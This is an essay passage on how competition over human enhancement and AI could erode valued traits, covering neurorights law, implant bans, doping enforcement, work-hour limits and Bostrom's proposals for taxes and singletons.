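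The cost of supporting owners might not matter for a long time. Suppose it lowers the growth rate of human-owned AI businesses by 0.02 a year, compared with businesses that support nobody. If the human-owned businesses began with 99 per cent of all wealth, it would take about 230 years for their share to fall to half, according to the selection formula. The decline would be slower if the owners grew richer without spending much more, because their food and concerts would then take up a shrinking part of the businesses' income.

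### When nobody needs people

Carlsmith's arrangement relies on people keeping what they own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they would. Companies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could take over these roles, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted, even if no AI rebelled. People could keep their votes and bank accounts for years while decisions increasingly served someone else's interests. Each loss of economic power would also make it harder to protect the rest through politics.

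The engineer has some power over her employer now because she can leave. Once agents write all the code, threatening to resign would achieve nothing. She might still live comfortably on her shares, but only while courts enforced her claim to them, and she would be relying for that on a government that no longer needed her taxes.

This is less worrying if institutions will look after people they don't need. Many countries pay pensions to people who will never work again. But pensioners can vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so both groups have a reason to defend the system. Nobody knows whether it would last if almost everyone depended on it.

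Merging with AI would protect the engineer's influence only if her brain contributed something useful to the AI that she couldn't convey through a keyboard. If the AI could do just as well without her brain, her employer could buy the AI and leave her out, so having the surgery would give her no more bargaining power than an unmerged person has. If her brain did contribute something but she could convey it by typing, she might have bargaining power without an implant.

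Torres doubts that most people would get the chance to merge anyway, arguing that the billionaires who own the technology have spent years separating themselves from everyone else and will never let the public join them. Torres's evidence is their gated communities and bunkers, which reflect how they like to live but give little indication of what they would charge for the technology. Companies often make more money by selling to everyone, as they did with mobile phones.

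Torres also asks who would own the computers on which digital minds ran, a question that would remain even if the technology became cheaper. An upload that fell out with the owner of its computer might have nowhere else to exist, whereas a phone owner who falls out with the manufacturer can buy a different phone. The upload would therefore need the courts' protection even more than an unmerged person living on her shares.

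### Using brain signals without merging

Pugnet's idea that AI could learn from brain recordings may be the most useful part of the case for merging. Hyperdimensional makes a similar point about tacit knowledge, which people can't easily put into words. An experienced engineer may sense that a design will cause trouble long before she can say why. If an interface could detect that unease, her AI assistant might learn to avoid such designs. The assistant would then serve her better in the way Carlsmith imagines, without her having to give up her brain, sleep or slow speech.

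A brain signal may show what someone wants without showing whether she approves of wanting it. When Altman was struggling to stay off the internet, a recording of his brain activity might have shown a strong desire to keep browsing, and an AI that learned from it would have offered him more to browse. The engineer's assistant could make the same mistake if it detected at midnight that she wanted to watch one more video. She wouldn't need an implant to tell it the next morning that she would rather have gone to bed.

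## What rights protect a person who refuses enhancement?

A surgeon who put an implant in the engineer's head without her consent would be committing a crime almost anywhere. The engineer is more likely to face an employer who leaves the choice to her but promotes someone else if she refuses. Laws could protect her brain data by requiring a firm to get her permission before recording or selling it. They could also protect the integrity of her body and mind by forbidding anyone to alter either without her consent, or protect her freedom to refuse by forbidding anyone to punish her for refusing. Most new laws on neurotechnology protect data. A few American states give the strongest legal protection to her freedom to refuse, though their legislators were mostly concerned about tracking chips.

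### From drug laws to brain scanners

Cognitive liberty is the freedom to decide what happens to one's own mind, including whether to refuse a change. The American lawyer Richard Glen Boire and the American scholar Wrye Sententia developed the idea in the early 2000s, partly in response to drug laws. In *Neuroethical Considerations* (2004), Sententia applied it to technologies that can affect or monitor thinking. She defined it as everyone's right to think independently, use their whole mind and control their own brain chemistry.

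This would let the engineer's colleague have an implant and the engineer refuse one. In 2003, the US Supreme Court considered whether the government could forcibly medicate Charles Sell, a dentist accused of fraud, to make him fit to stand trial. Boire and Sententia's organisation supported Sell, and the court allowed forced medication only under strict conditions. But Sell was resisting the government, while the engineer may face pressure from a private employer. The First Amendment, on which Sententia partly relied, limits only the government and would not protect the engineer from that employer.

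Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, extended the idea to companies in her book *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023). She argues that cognitive liberty should be a human right that combines self-determination, mental privacy and freedom of thought. She later co-chaired the expert group that prepared a recommendation on neurotechnology for UNESCO, according to ITEdgeNews' *Ethics of neurotechnology*.

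Farahany defends both the freedom to enhance and the freedom to refuse, but competition can bring them into conflict. When the engineer's colleague gets an implant, he doesn't violate any of her rights, but his choice puts pressure on her to get one too.

### Two lists of neurorights

Neurorights are proposed or enacted legal protections for the brain, mental life and brain data. The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four of them in 2017:

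- **Cognitive liberty**, which they treat only as a right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology.
- **Mental privacy**, which protects information about a person's brain from people who have no permission to collect or use it.
- **Mental integrity**, which protects people from harmful changes to their brain activity.
- **Psychological continuity**, which protects a person's sense of being the same person over time.

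Under one definition, an act threatens mental integrity only if it directly manipulates signals in the brain, lacks the person's informed consent and causes harm. An engineer who signed a consent form because she wanted a promotion would have trouble showing that she had not given informed consent. She would have to rely on cognitive liberty instead, and a court would have to decide whether the prospect of losing a promotion amounts to coercion.

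The right to psychological continuity comes closest to addressing value drift. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017) describes a man who had used a brain stimulator for depression for seven years and began to wonder whether his behaviour towards other people came from the device, his depression or something deeper in himself. But Ienca and Andorno are mainly concerned with changes made without valid consent, so this right would probably not stop the engineer from accepting a hundred small edits.

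In 2017 the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and his colleagues predicted that pressure to adopt enhancements would change social norms and lead to new forms of discrimination. They said they could easily imagine "an augmentation arms race". They wanted governments to add neurorights to human rights treaties and agree on limits for enhancement. The list of neurorights they later promoted contains mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental augmentation and protection from bias. The Tällberg Foundation's *Understanding—and Protecting—Neurorights* describes the right of access as a call for guidelines based on justice and equality.

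Fair access would help people who want an implant and can't afford one, but it could make things harder for people who don't want one. Suppose the engineer is competing with nine others for a post, and only two of them can afford implants, which leaves seven rivals without one. If the government pays for everyone's implant and only she refuses, all nine rivals will have one. Her employer could also correctly say that she had the same opportunity as everybody else.

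Another of the 2017 proposals might help her more. Yuste and Goering suggest limiting people's ability to sell their neural data or to take money for letting someone write activity into their brains. They compare this to the US ban on selling organs. A promotion is also a financial reward, so such a law might stop a firm from offering promotions in return for implants. It would also stop her colleague from accepting the offer, even if he wanted the implant anyway.

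### Chile's constitution and a headset

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to protect the brain. The amendment, *Ley Núm. 21.383* (Diario Oficial de la República de Chile, 2021), requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and psychological integrity. It also requires legislators to regulate the use of technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and information derived from it. It does not mention work or a right to refuse enhancement.

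Guido Girardi, one of the senators who proposed the amendment, soon brought a case that tested it. In March 2022 he received an Insight, a headband that records the brain's electrical activity, from the American company Emotiv. The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) gives his account of what followed. He accepted the company's terms, set up an account and chose the free licence. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, but he could not export them unless he paid. He also complained that the company kept brain data for research even after users closed their accounts.

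Emotiv replied that he had expressly consented, had listed only hypothetical risks and could have asked the company to delete his data. It also argued that Chile's data protection law did not cover the research data, because they were anonymous and therefore counted as statistics under that law.

The court ruled for Girardi on 9 August 2023. Chilean law already required express and informed consent to scientific research on people, and the judges held that a customer does not give this consent merely by buying and using a device. The company needed separate consent that stated the purpose of the research. The court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to assess the headband. The court found violations of his rights to privacy and to physical and psychological integrity, although the headband recorded his brain activity without altering it.

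The ruling could help a worker who agreed to wear a headset for safety and then found that her employer was using the recordings to rank staff. A Chilean court might hold that she had agreed only to the safety use. The ruling offers much less to a worker who refuses to wear one, because nobody has her data or has touched her brain. She would have to persuade a court that psychological integrity includes freedom from pressure. Padilla Parga, in *Derecho del trabajo*, considers how the amendment might affect employment and argues against immediately adopting neurorights in Chilean labour law.

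### Brain data and feelings at work

American states have concentrated on neural data, which *State of Mind* (Issar, Shugrue and Houghtlin, 2026) describes as information that comes directly from measuring activity in a person's nervous system. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to such data in 2024, and other states have followed. Colorado protects neural data only if a company uses or intends to use them to identify someone. California includes signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, but Connecticut, whose law took effect in July 2026, does not. California's privacy law also covers employees, unlike most other states' privacy laws.

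Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) finds that the bills introduced in 2026 generally require companies to get a person's consent before processing neural data. Consent protects employees less than customers, because a customer who dislikes the terms can buy a different headband, while an employee may have to find a different job. GeekWire's *Microchipped at work* quotes a supporter of Washington state's law on implants, who argues that an employer's power over staff makes "true, uncoerced consent impossible".

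There is no federal law on neural data. The U.S. Senate's *MIND Act of 2025* would direct the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, to study how the country should govern such data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025) notes that the bill would not create a new system of regulation. Three Democratic senators introduced it in September 2025, and PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* lists it as in committee. Even if Congress passed it, the engineer would gain no new right until legislators acted on the study.

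Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not, for example, use a headset to check whether an engineer is bored. The ban would not stop a bus company from monitoring drivers for fatigue, because the act does not count tiredness as an emotion. Tech Policy Press' *Habeas Cogitationem* imagines a driver monitored this way and suggests that access to brain data could one day be a condition of employment.

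The EU ban protects private information and also makes some edits less profitable, because a firm that can't measure boredom will find it harder to reward workers who have removed it. But the firm could still count the invoices each person checked in a day and promote the ones whose implants kept them from getting bored.

UNESCO's recommendation has the strongest written protections. Its member states adopted it in November 2025, and UNESCO's summary describes protections for data, integrity and refusal. Under it, firms should use neurotechnology at work only if employees actively opt in, and employees should be able to opt out at any time. Employers should decide together with staff whether to introduce it. Countries should ensure that their rules on enhancement don't lead to discrimination. The recommendation advises against any use in healthy children meant only to improve performance,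 which would seem to cover the attention headbands that some Chinese schools have tried.

The summary warns of the engineer's problem, that neurotechnology at work can create "implicit pressure to comply" and lead to discrimination against people who refuse. But the recommendation is non-binding guidance, which governments can use as a basis for their own policies (UN News, 2025). Until a government does so, the engineer can show it to her employer but can't sue under it.

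### A promotion for people with implants

Suppose the engineer's firm has five posts for team leaders. It gives them only to people with a brain implant for directing AI agents, though it tells staff that implants are optional. The engineer is otherwise the best candidate, but she doesn't want surgery.

| Law or proposal | What it mainly protects | Does it reach this case? |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana's implant law (2020) | Freedom to refuse | Yes, because the implant is a condition of the post |
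| California's implant law (2007) | Bodily integrity and freedom to refuse | Probably, if the implant transmits identifying information |
| Washington's implant law (2026) | Bodily integrity and freedom to refuse | Perhaps, if a court finds coercion and counts the implant as a microchip |
| UNESCO's recommendation (2025) | Data, integrity and freedom to refuse | Yes in principle, but she can't enforce it |
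| Chile's constitution (2021) | Integrity and data | Doubtful, because nobody has altered or recorded her brain |
| US state laws on neural data | Data | No |
| The proposed MIND Act | Data | No, it would only order a study |
| The EU ban on inferring emotions at work | Data about feelings | No |

Indiana gives people who refuse enhancement the clearest protection. According to FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 22. Labor and Safety § 22-5-8-2*, an employer may not require an employee to have a device implanted as a condition of holding a particular position or receiving extra pay. An employer also may not discriminate in pay or terms of employment against someone who refuses. Counsel Stack's *Indiana § 22-5-8-1* (2026) defines a device to include anything acoustic, optical, mechanical, electronic, medical or molecular, so a brain implant qualifies.

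The firm could still argue that it never required surgery and merely chose people who already had implants. That defence would be weak if the firm had told staff that only people with implants could lead a team. It would be stronger if the firm had never stated the policy and nobody had asked the engineer to get an implant, because she would then have to prove both that the policy existed and that she had lost the post for refusing an implant.

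The California Legislature's *SB 362* (2007) forbids anyone to require, coerce or compel another person to have an identification device implanted under the skin. Coercion includes making a job, promotion or other benefit depend on consent. The law covers only devices that can transmit personal information, such as a name or a unique identifying number. A wireless brain implant might well do this, but an employer could try to avoid the law by choosing one that doesn't transmit such information.

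In California, the engineer would also find it harder to claim damages than a colleague who gave in to the pressure and got the implant. The section on damages allows "a person who is implanted" in violation of the law to sue, and the time limit for suing runs from the date of the implant, but she refused and has none. A court could fine the firm up to $10,000, plus $1,000 for each day the violation continued. A year of violations would cost at most $375,000, which a large firm might consider a small price for faster team leaders.

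The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2303* (2026), which took effect in June 2026, forbids employers to "request, require, or coerce" an employee to have a microchip implanted. Even asking is a violation, and any employee harmed by a violation can sue, whether or not she has a chip. But the law does not mention promotion. It covers only chips that hold an identification number and personal information readable by an external scanner, and GeekWire describes its target as simple radio tags, so it might not cover a brain implant.

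Washington is the 14th state to pass a law of this kind, according to Fortune (2026), and Wisconsin was the first, in 2006. Nevada's law may be the strictest, since it stops workers from getting chips even voluntarily, according to Route Fifty's *Businesses can’t require microchip implants for workers under new Washington law* (2026). If a rule like Nevada's covered brain implants, it would protect the engineer from rivals as well as from her employer, but it would also restrict her colleague's freedom to enhance himself.

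Ordinary discrimination law would help only some people. In the United States, the engineer might have a claim if she refused for religious reasons, or if a disability made the surgery dangerous. Wanting to keep her mind as it is would not be enough by itself.

Her position would be weaker still if the firm wanted team leaders who had taken a pill to shorten their sleep. The California and Washington laws would not apply, because nothing goes under the skin. Indiana's law covers devices that a person swallows or inhales, and the word "molecular" in its definition might conceivably include some drugs, but the law firm Jackson Lewis considers the definition's exact scope unclear.

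The firm could also stop mentioning implants and promote whoever completed the most projects. If people with implants completed more, they would get all five posts, and Indiana's law would probably not apply, because the firm had rewarded output rather than a device. California's broader definition of coercion includes any means that would lead a reasonable person to accept an implant she would otherwise refuse, so it might cover a target that nobody could meet without one. But it would be hard to prove that a firm had set its target to make employees accept implants. Many Americans expect pressure to get brain chips, and if they are right, much of that pressure may come from rewards for output.

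### Can a soldier say no?

A soldier who disobeys a lawful order can go to prison, so a soldier's consent to enhancement is even less voluntary than an employee's. Armed forces are also unusually interested in enhancement. Yuste and Goering recall hearing staff at two US research agencies discuss plans to give soldiers and intelligence analysts greater mental abilities.

Many of the new protections do not extend to the military. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for military purposes. Washington State's implant law covers private firms and state and local government, but its list of employers does not mention the federal government, which runs the US armed forces.

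US soldiers have some right to refuse treatments that regulators have not approved. Federal law generally requires their consent before the military gives them a drug for an unapproved use, though the president can waive this requirement for a particular operation. In 2004 a federal court stopped the military from giving troops an anthrax vaccine without their consent, because regulators had not properly approved it for use against inhaled anthrax. Regulators approved that use the following year, and the military later made the vaccine compulsory again for many troops.

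A soldier's right to refuse can therefore shrink once regulators decide that a treatment is safe and effective. If they approved a pill that removed the need for sleep, a commander might be able to order soldiers to take it. Brain surgery would be a much bigger step, and a rule about vaccines probably would not allow a commander to order it. But a commander may not need to give an order. The air force's go pills were officially voluntary, yet a commander could ground a pilot who refused them.

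Soldiers can with some reason be given less freedom to refuse enhancement than office workers, because a sentry who falls asleep can get other people killed and soldiers already accept risks that no office could impose. But these reasons support keeping a sentry awake for a night much more strongly than they support changing how she sleeps for life. She will probably leave the army after some years, and an irreversible edit would still affect her afterward.

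Yuste and Goering want strict regulation of military neurotechnology and say that any moratorium should be global and led by the United Nations. They presumably want it to be global because a country that let its soldiers refuse enhancement might fear an enemy that required it.

### Are new rights the answer?

Some critics think existing rights already give enough protection. International law protects freedom of thought without exceptions, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental as well as physical integrity. Adding a new right for every new technology could also lead to "rights inflation", in which people start to see human rights as a list of everything desirable and take the most important ones less seriously.

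Ienca and Andorno accept that rights inflation is a danger but think their four rights avoid it. They argue that the older rights come from a time when nobody could read or change brain activity with much precision. The EU Charter's right to mental integrity, for example, does not explicitly refer to neurotechnology. They also point to genetics, where new technology led to a right not to know one's own genetic information.

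The Emotiv case gives some support to both sides. Much of the ruling rests on older law, including a right to privacy and a statute on consent to research, and the court also relied on a missing customs certificate. Even without the amendment, a judge could probably have ordered Emotiv to delete the data. But the court also ordered an assessment of the headband, although Chile's health authorities had said it needed no authorisation. The judges described the amendment as a direct mandate to protect people, and it may have made them more willing to order the assessment.

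Rainey (2023), in *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges*, argues that neurorights can't be new human rights, because cognitive liberty and mental integrity are best understood as privileges, and legal protections are poorly suited to privileges. The argument relies on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between claims and privileges. A lender has a claim to repayment, which means that the borrower has a duty to pay. A job applicant has only a privilege. She does nothing wrong by applying, but nobody has a duty to hire her.

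If cognitive liberty is only a privilege, an engineer does nothing wrong by refusing an implant, but her employer has no duty to promote her. Indiana's law suggests, in reply to Rainey, that legislators can still impose a specific duty on employers not to penalise refusal, which would give the engineer a claim she can enforce in court.

Neurorights are vaguely defined, which is a problem even for their supporters. *Minding Rights* (2023) finds that many discussions leave their philosophical and legal assumptions unstated, or rely on assumptions that conflict. To address this, it proposes minimal shared definitions of mental privacy, mental integrity and cognitive liberty. Shared definitions would make it easier for lawyers in different countries to discuss the same right, but a judge would still have to decide whether losing a promotion for refusing enhancement violated it.

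Indiana's law leaves the judge much less to decide. It never mentions the mind, yet it would help the engineer more than anything in Chile's constitution. But it covers only devices, so an employer could switch to drugs or gene therapy. A broad right to cognitive liberty would be harder to avoid in this way. A legislature could combine the two by forbidding employers to penalise anyone for refusing a change to her body or brain, whatever the method. The engineer could then refuse the implant, the pill and the edit to her boredom without being penalised by her employer. She could still lose the promotion to a colleague who had accepted all three and got more work done, unless other rules changed what competition rewards.

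## Could rules change what competition rewards?

Suppose the engineer's firm capped everyone's work at 60 hours a week. Her colleague could still take the treatment and gain 56 waking hours, but he couldn't spend them at work, so giving up sleep would no longer win him the promotion. Bostrom thinks that if competition would otherwise remove traits people value, people can keep them only by changing what the competition rewards.

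### Prevent the rivals or change the contest

Bostrom argues that being fitter doesn't make an agent deserve to win. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call that a good result. He considers two remedies. People could prevent agents that give up valued traits from arising, or arrange society so that those who keep the traits do well.

He calls the first remedy, prevention, a "non-starter". Even uploads that checked every copy would change as they learned and enhanced themselves, and preventing every dangerous change might require a society to ban experiments and never reorganise itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people already have the preferences he fears, and he sees no ethical way to make those preferences disappear. He would use prevention only against clear and specific dangers, for example by outlawing the creation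 of powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

Laws and customs already help determine who succeeds, and the second remedy relies on this. A gifted thief does well in a town with no police and badly in a town with many. Bostrom therefore denies that favouring eudaemonic agents would mean supporting the weak.

A government could ban the outsourcing of mental work, but if outsourcing is as efficient as Bostrom assumes, a ban would be expensive. He prefers a tax on outsourcing and subsidies for eudaemonic minds. People would then outsource only where they gained most from it, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic minds to thrive.

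Suppose a treatment removes the need for sleep. People who have had it and people who still sleep each own half of a country's wealth, but the sleepless group's half grows by 5 per cent a year and the sleepers' half by 3 per cent. If the government banned the treatment, all the wealth would grow by 3 per cent. If it instead taxed 1 per cent of the sleepless group's wealth each year and gave the money to the sleepers, both halves would grow by 4 per cent. The sleepers would keep their share and be richer than under the ban. But this works only if sleepless people keep working as hard after the tax, and can't hide that they've had the treatment or move abroad.

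Bostrom doesn't want to tax non-eudaemonic agents out of existence. Robots that owned property and felt nothing could benefit eudaemonic agents by creating so much wealth that eudaemonic agents had more in total, even if their share was smaller.

### Why not leave it to individual choice?

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that free choice would be enough to sustain activities like choral singing. Someone who trusts markets might argue that people who value choirs will pay for them, and that governments shouldn't subsidise singing because they don't usually tax investment to make people enjoy their money sooner.

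Property may not be secure. Efficient agents might rob eudaemonic agents openly, or persuade a government to pass laws in their own favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to come out ahead.

Values may also change. If a tenth of the musicians' children in each generation preferred tireless work, and nobody moved the other way, fewer than half of the families would still make music after seven generations. Competition could easily produce this one-way shift, since a musician may give up music for money, but someone who has lost the taste for music has little reason to regain it. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which a person authorises people she trusts, or a copy of herself, to reverse changes that she would not have approved beforehand. These could help people who want to stay as they are, but they would not restrain anyone else.

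The last reason is free riding. A million people might each be willing to pay $100 to make sure that somebody will still be singing in a thousand years. Together they could put $100 million into what Bostrom calls a "eudaemonics conservation fund". But the fund would do just as well without any one person's $100, so each has a reason to spend the money on something else, and if they all do, the fund gets nothing. People do give to charities that face the same problem, so a voluntary fund would probably raise some money, but less than its supporters would like.

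### Would a local rule hold?

If only one country taxed sleepless workers, firms elsewhere could outproduce its firms. Bostrom argues that selection would then "reemerge at a higher level", between countries instead of between people. Countries that protected leisure would shrink in importance or drop the policy, and some might drop it early because they foresaw this decline. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside rival.

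*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton by its ability to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, including taxes. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

How soon a local rule would fail depends on the size of the outsiders' advantage. As with individuals, a small difference in growth rates could take centuries to matter, while a large one could matter in less than ten years. Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger for uploads that can copy themselves than for people with ordinary bodies. It also assumes that outsiders can compete for the same rewards, which is not always true.

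### Sport without a world government

Sport has the best-known working ban on enhancement. The World Anti-Doping Code sets common rules "across all sports and countries", according to World Bowls' *WADA publishes final versions of 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*. The current version dates from 2021, according to Sport Integrity Australia, and a new one takes effect on 1 January 2027. Organisers can enforce the code because they control the prize. Drugs may make a sprinter faster, but organisers can still deny him an Olympic medal.

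The first Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas in May 2026, tested the ban on performance-enhancing drugs by allowing athletes to use them. Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026) reports that three "clean" athletes won their events. The swimmer who beat a world record received a $1 million bonus, but international sports bodies will not recognise his time, according to Outlook India's *Enhanced Games 2026* (2026). Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026) argues that if drugs barely raise the limits of performance, the Games are only a less credible version of conventional sport.

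The league may still attract athletes. Stewart (2026), in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*, reports the swimmer's claim that eight national-team members, some of them Olympic champions, had asked him how to enter the next Games. Armstrong competed without drugs, so these athletes may want the money more than the enhancement. One evening of sport is also weak evidence of how audiences would respond to a large advantage. If the enhanced sprinters had run the 100 metres in eight seconds, audiences might have cared less about who recognised the record.

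Many athletes in the official system break its doping rules. Researchers estimate how many by using surveys that disguise individual answers. The table compares their estimates with positive tests. The first row comes from *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 34 studies. The other rows come from a review, *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

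| Athletes | Doped in past year, from surveys | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive athletes in studies covering several sports | 14.1% | About 1% |
| World Athletics Championships, 2011 | 43.6% | 0.5% |
| Pan-Arab Games, Doha | 57.1% | 3.6% |

The survey figures are rough. In the studies that checked, an average of 29 per cent of respondents had not followed the instructions. Even so, the figures are far higher than the share of tested athletes whom sports bodies punish, which Sagoe and colleagues put at 0.6 to 0.7 per cent a year. If 14 per cent of the same athletes were doping, each doper would have about a one in twenty chance of being punished in a given year. The ban may still limit how much athletes take, since larger doses could be harder to hide.

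### Drivers, doctors and pilots

Limits on working hours are closer to what the engineer needs. As of 2020, American truck drivers could drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day and then had to take at least 10 hours off, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since December 2017, nearly all trucks have had to carry an electronic device that records the hours.

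The devices made drivers obey the limit more often. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the worst violations fell by about 36 per cent at first, and by more than half once the government strictly enforced the requirement. The researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller compared small carriers with large ones that already had the devices. University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that carriers with a single truck had 43 per cent fewer violations of the hours rules but 26 per cent more for unsafe driving, such as speeding. Drivers apparently hurried to cover more miles in the hours they had left. Crashes at small carriers did not fall and may have risen.

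The engineer's rivals could respond to a 60-hour limit in the same way. They would have no competitive reason to give up sleep, but they might remove boredom or grief to get more out of each hour. A limit on hours could protect sleep and evenings off while increasing the pressure to remove emotions.

American hospitals show how people hide overwork when they report their own hours. In 2003, under pressure from Congress, the body that accredits training programmes limited trainee doctors to an average of 80 hours a week, according to *Resident perceptions of the impact of duty hour restrictions on resident-attending interactions*. The engineer's 90-hour weeks would break that rule. Hospitals have a strong reason to comply, because a programme that breaks the rules can lose its accreditation. But that would hurt trainees too, so they have a reason to keep quiet about working too many hours.

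Dziorny, Orenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Pediatric trainees systematically under-report duty hour violations*, used a Philadelphia children's hospital's computer records to work out when trainees were at work, and compared the results with the trainees' own reports. In 37 per cent of the 603 four-week periods studied, the records showed more violations of the limits on shift length and rest than the trainees had reported, and in 18 per cent they showed fewer. Half of the overlong shifts ran over by no more than 36 minutes. Some of the evasion was well meant, since trainees in other studies said they felt guilty about leaving sick patients. In a survey at another hospital, *Perceptions of the 2011 ACGME duty hour requirements among residents*, 95 per cent of trainees said their hospital enforced the rules, but 80 per cent thought that breaking them could be justified.

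Dziorny and colleagues point out that airlines already use objective systems to track duty time. A pilot would also find it hard to hide a flight, because airport staff and passengers know when it left.

These limits have survived without a singleton partly because the work has to be done in a particular place. A hospital in Ohio can't send its emergency patients overnight to doctors in a country with no limit, and a truck has to use roads where inspectors can stop it. But the engineer's code could be written anywhere, so a national limit on her hours would be much more exposed to the foreign competition Bostrom describes, unless her country also restricted what its firms could buy from abroad.

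### Policing a brain or a copy

Drug tests work only for a short time after a dose, because the body clears the drug. Inspectors could find a permanent gene edit much later, and an implant would show up on a scan. An edit would be harder to prove if it copied a natural mutation. If the engineer's colleague had been given a natural short sleeper's mutation, he could say he was born with it, and inspectors could refute him only with an older sample of his DNA. It would be harder still to show that he no longer got bored, and inspectors would need access to his brain data, which the new privacy laws are meant to restrict.

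Punishment would also be difficult. An athlete who returns from a ban may have lost the benefit of the drug, but the colleague would still not need sleep after a two-year suspension. His employer would have to exclude him for life or force him to have brain surgery to reverse the edit, and forced surgery would violate the same right to bodily integrity that protects the engineer.

Uploads would be easier to inspect in one way, because an auditor could compare a mind with an approved version, bit by bit. But a single hidden copy that doubled every week would become more than a thousand in ten weeks, so a yearly inspection would come far too late. Copies need computers and electricity, which are harder to hide than a file. A government could therefore limit copying by tracking large data centres, without inspecting the minds themselves, but it would need the cooperation of every country with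 enough computers to run many copies.

Rules about hours, copies and money have an advantage over bans on particular edits, because enforcing them doesn't require anyone to examine a person's mind. They also leave people free to edit themselves for their own reasons, such as giving up sleep to have time to learn the cello.

### The price of control

Carlsmith accepts that the best futures would probably require a lot of control over competition, at least from agents that want only to grow. But he finds the possible controls frightening. Governments might have to forbid people to create certain kinds of mind, or limit reproduction, new technology and the settlement of space. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

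Carlsmith warns that strong central control may turn out worse than the ideal version its supporters usually imagine. It could produce a totalitarian state, or a stagnant world with a single culture, where those in charge keep newcomers out like an old guild. Even a well-meaning authority would need great foresight, since selection can act on firms, ideas and factions within the government as well as on individuals.

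Bostrom argues that a singleton need not run people's lives. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code whose followers favored one another, giving outsiders a reason to adopt it. It could allow experiments and step in if one turned out badly. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that people hardly noticed.

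Bostrom also admits that a singleton puts "all the eggs" in one basket. When a country ruins its economy today, its people can leave or copy their neighbours, or the country may eventually fall behind. Nobody could leave a bad singleton, and surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce this danger by keeping many different societies within it.

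A singleton might interfere very little, but it could not be weak. Bostrom's definition requires it to be able to defeat every threat to its supremacy, and a government that can do this can also do much more if its leaders change. It would also need a lot of information, such as who had given up boredom if it wanted to tax them. A singleton that only counted computers and limited copying would be less intrusive, but it would protect fewer traits. Bostrom leaves open whether anyone should try to build one now, since it could reduce some risks and increase others.

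### Rivals who would miss what they lost

If both engineers would rather keep sleeping, they need only a pact they can trust, but each would still be tempted to cheat because taking the treatment alone raises a player's score from 3 to 4 in their original game. If a cheat had a one in twenty chance of being caught, roughly the chance for athletes who dope, the penalty would have to exceed 20 points to deter her. If the chance were one in two, any penalty over 2 points would be enough. Better checks would therefore let them keep the pact with mild penalties, and both would have a reason to accept the checks. They would need a world government only if too many of their competitors were beyond the pact's reach.

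A colleague who wouldn't miss sleep might join the pact for a small payment. If he also values the extra output, the engineer would have to pay him more, or rely on an hours limit or a tax that applies whether or not he agrees. A tax would suit him better than a ban, since he could keep working all night and some of his earnings would support people who sing. But he might move to a country without the tax, so this remedy depends much more on how far the law reaches.

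Paying a rival to slow down would fail if he wanted growth for its own sake. He would agree only if the money bought him more growth than he lost by waiting, and he would spend all of it on growing.
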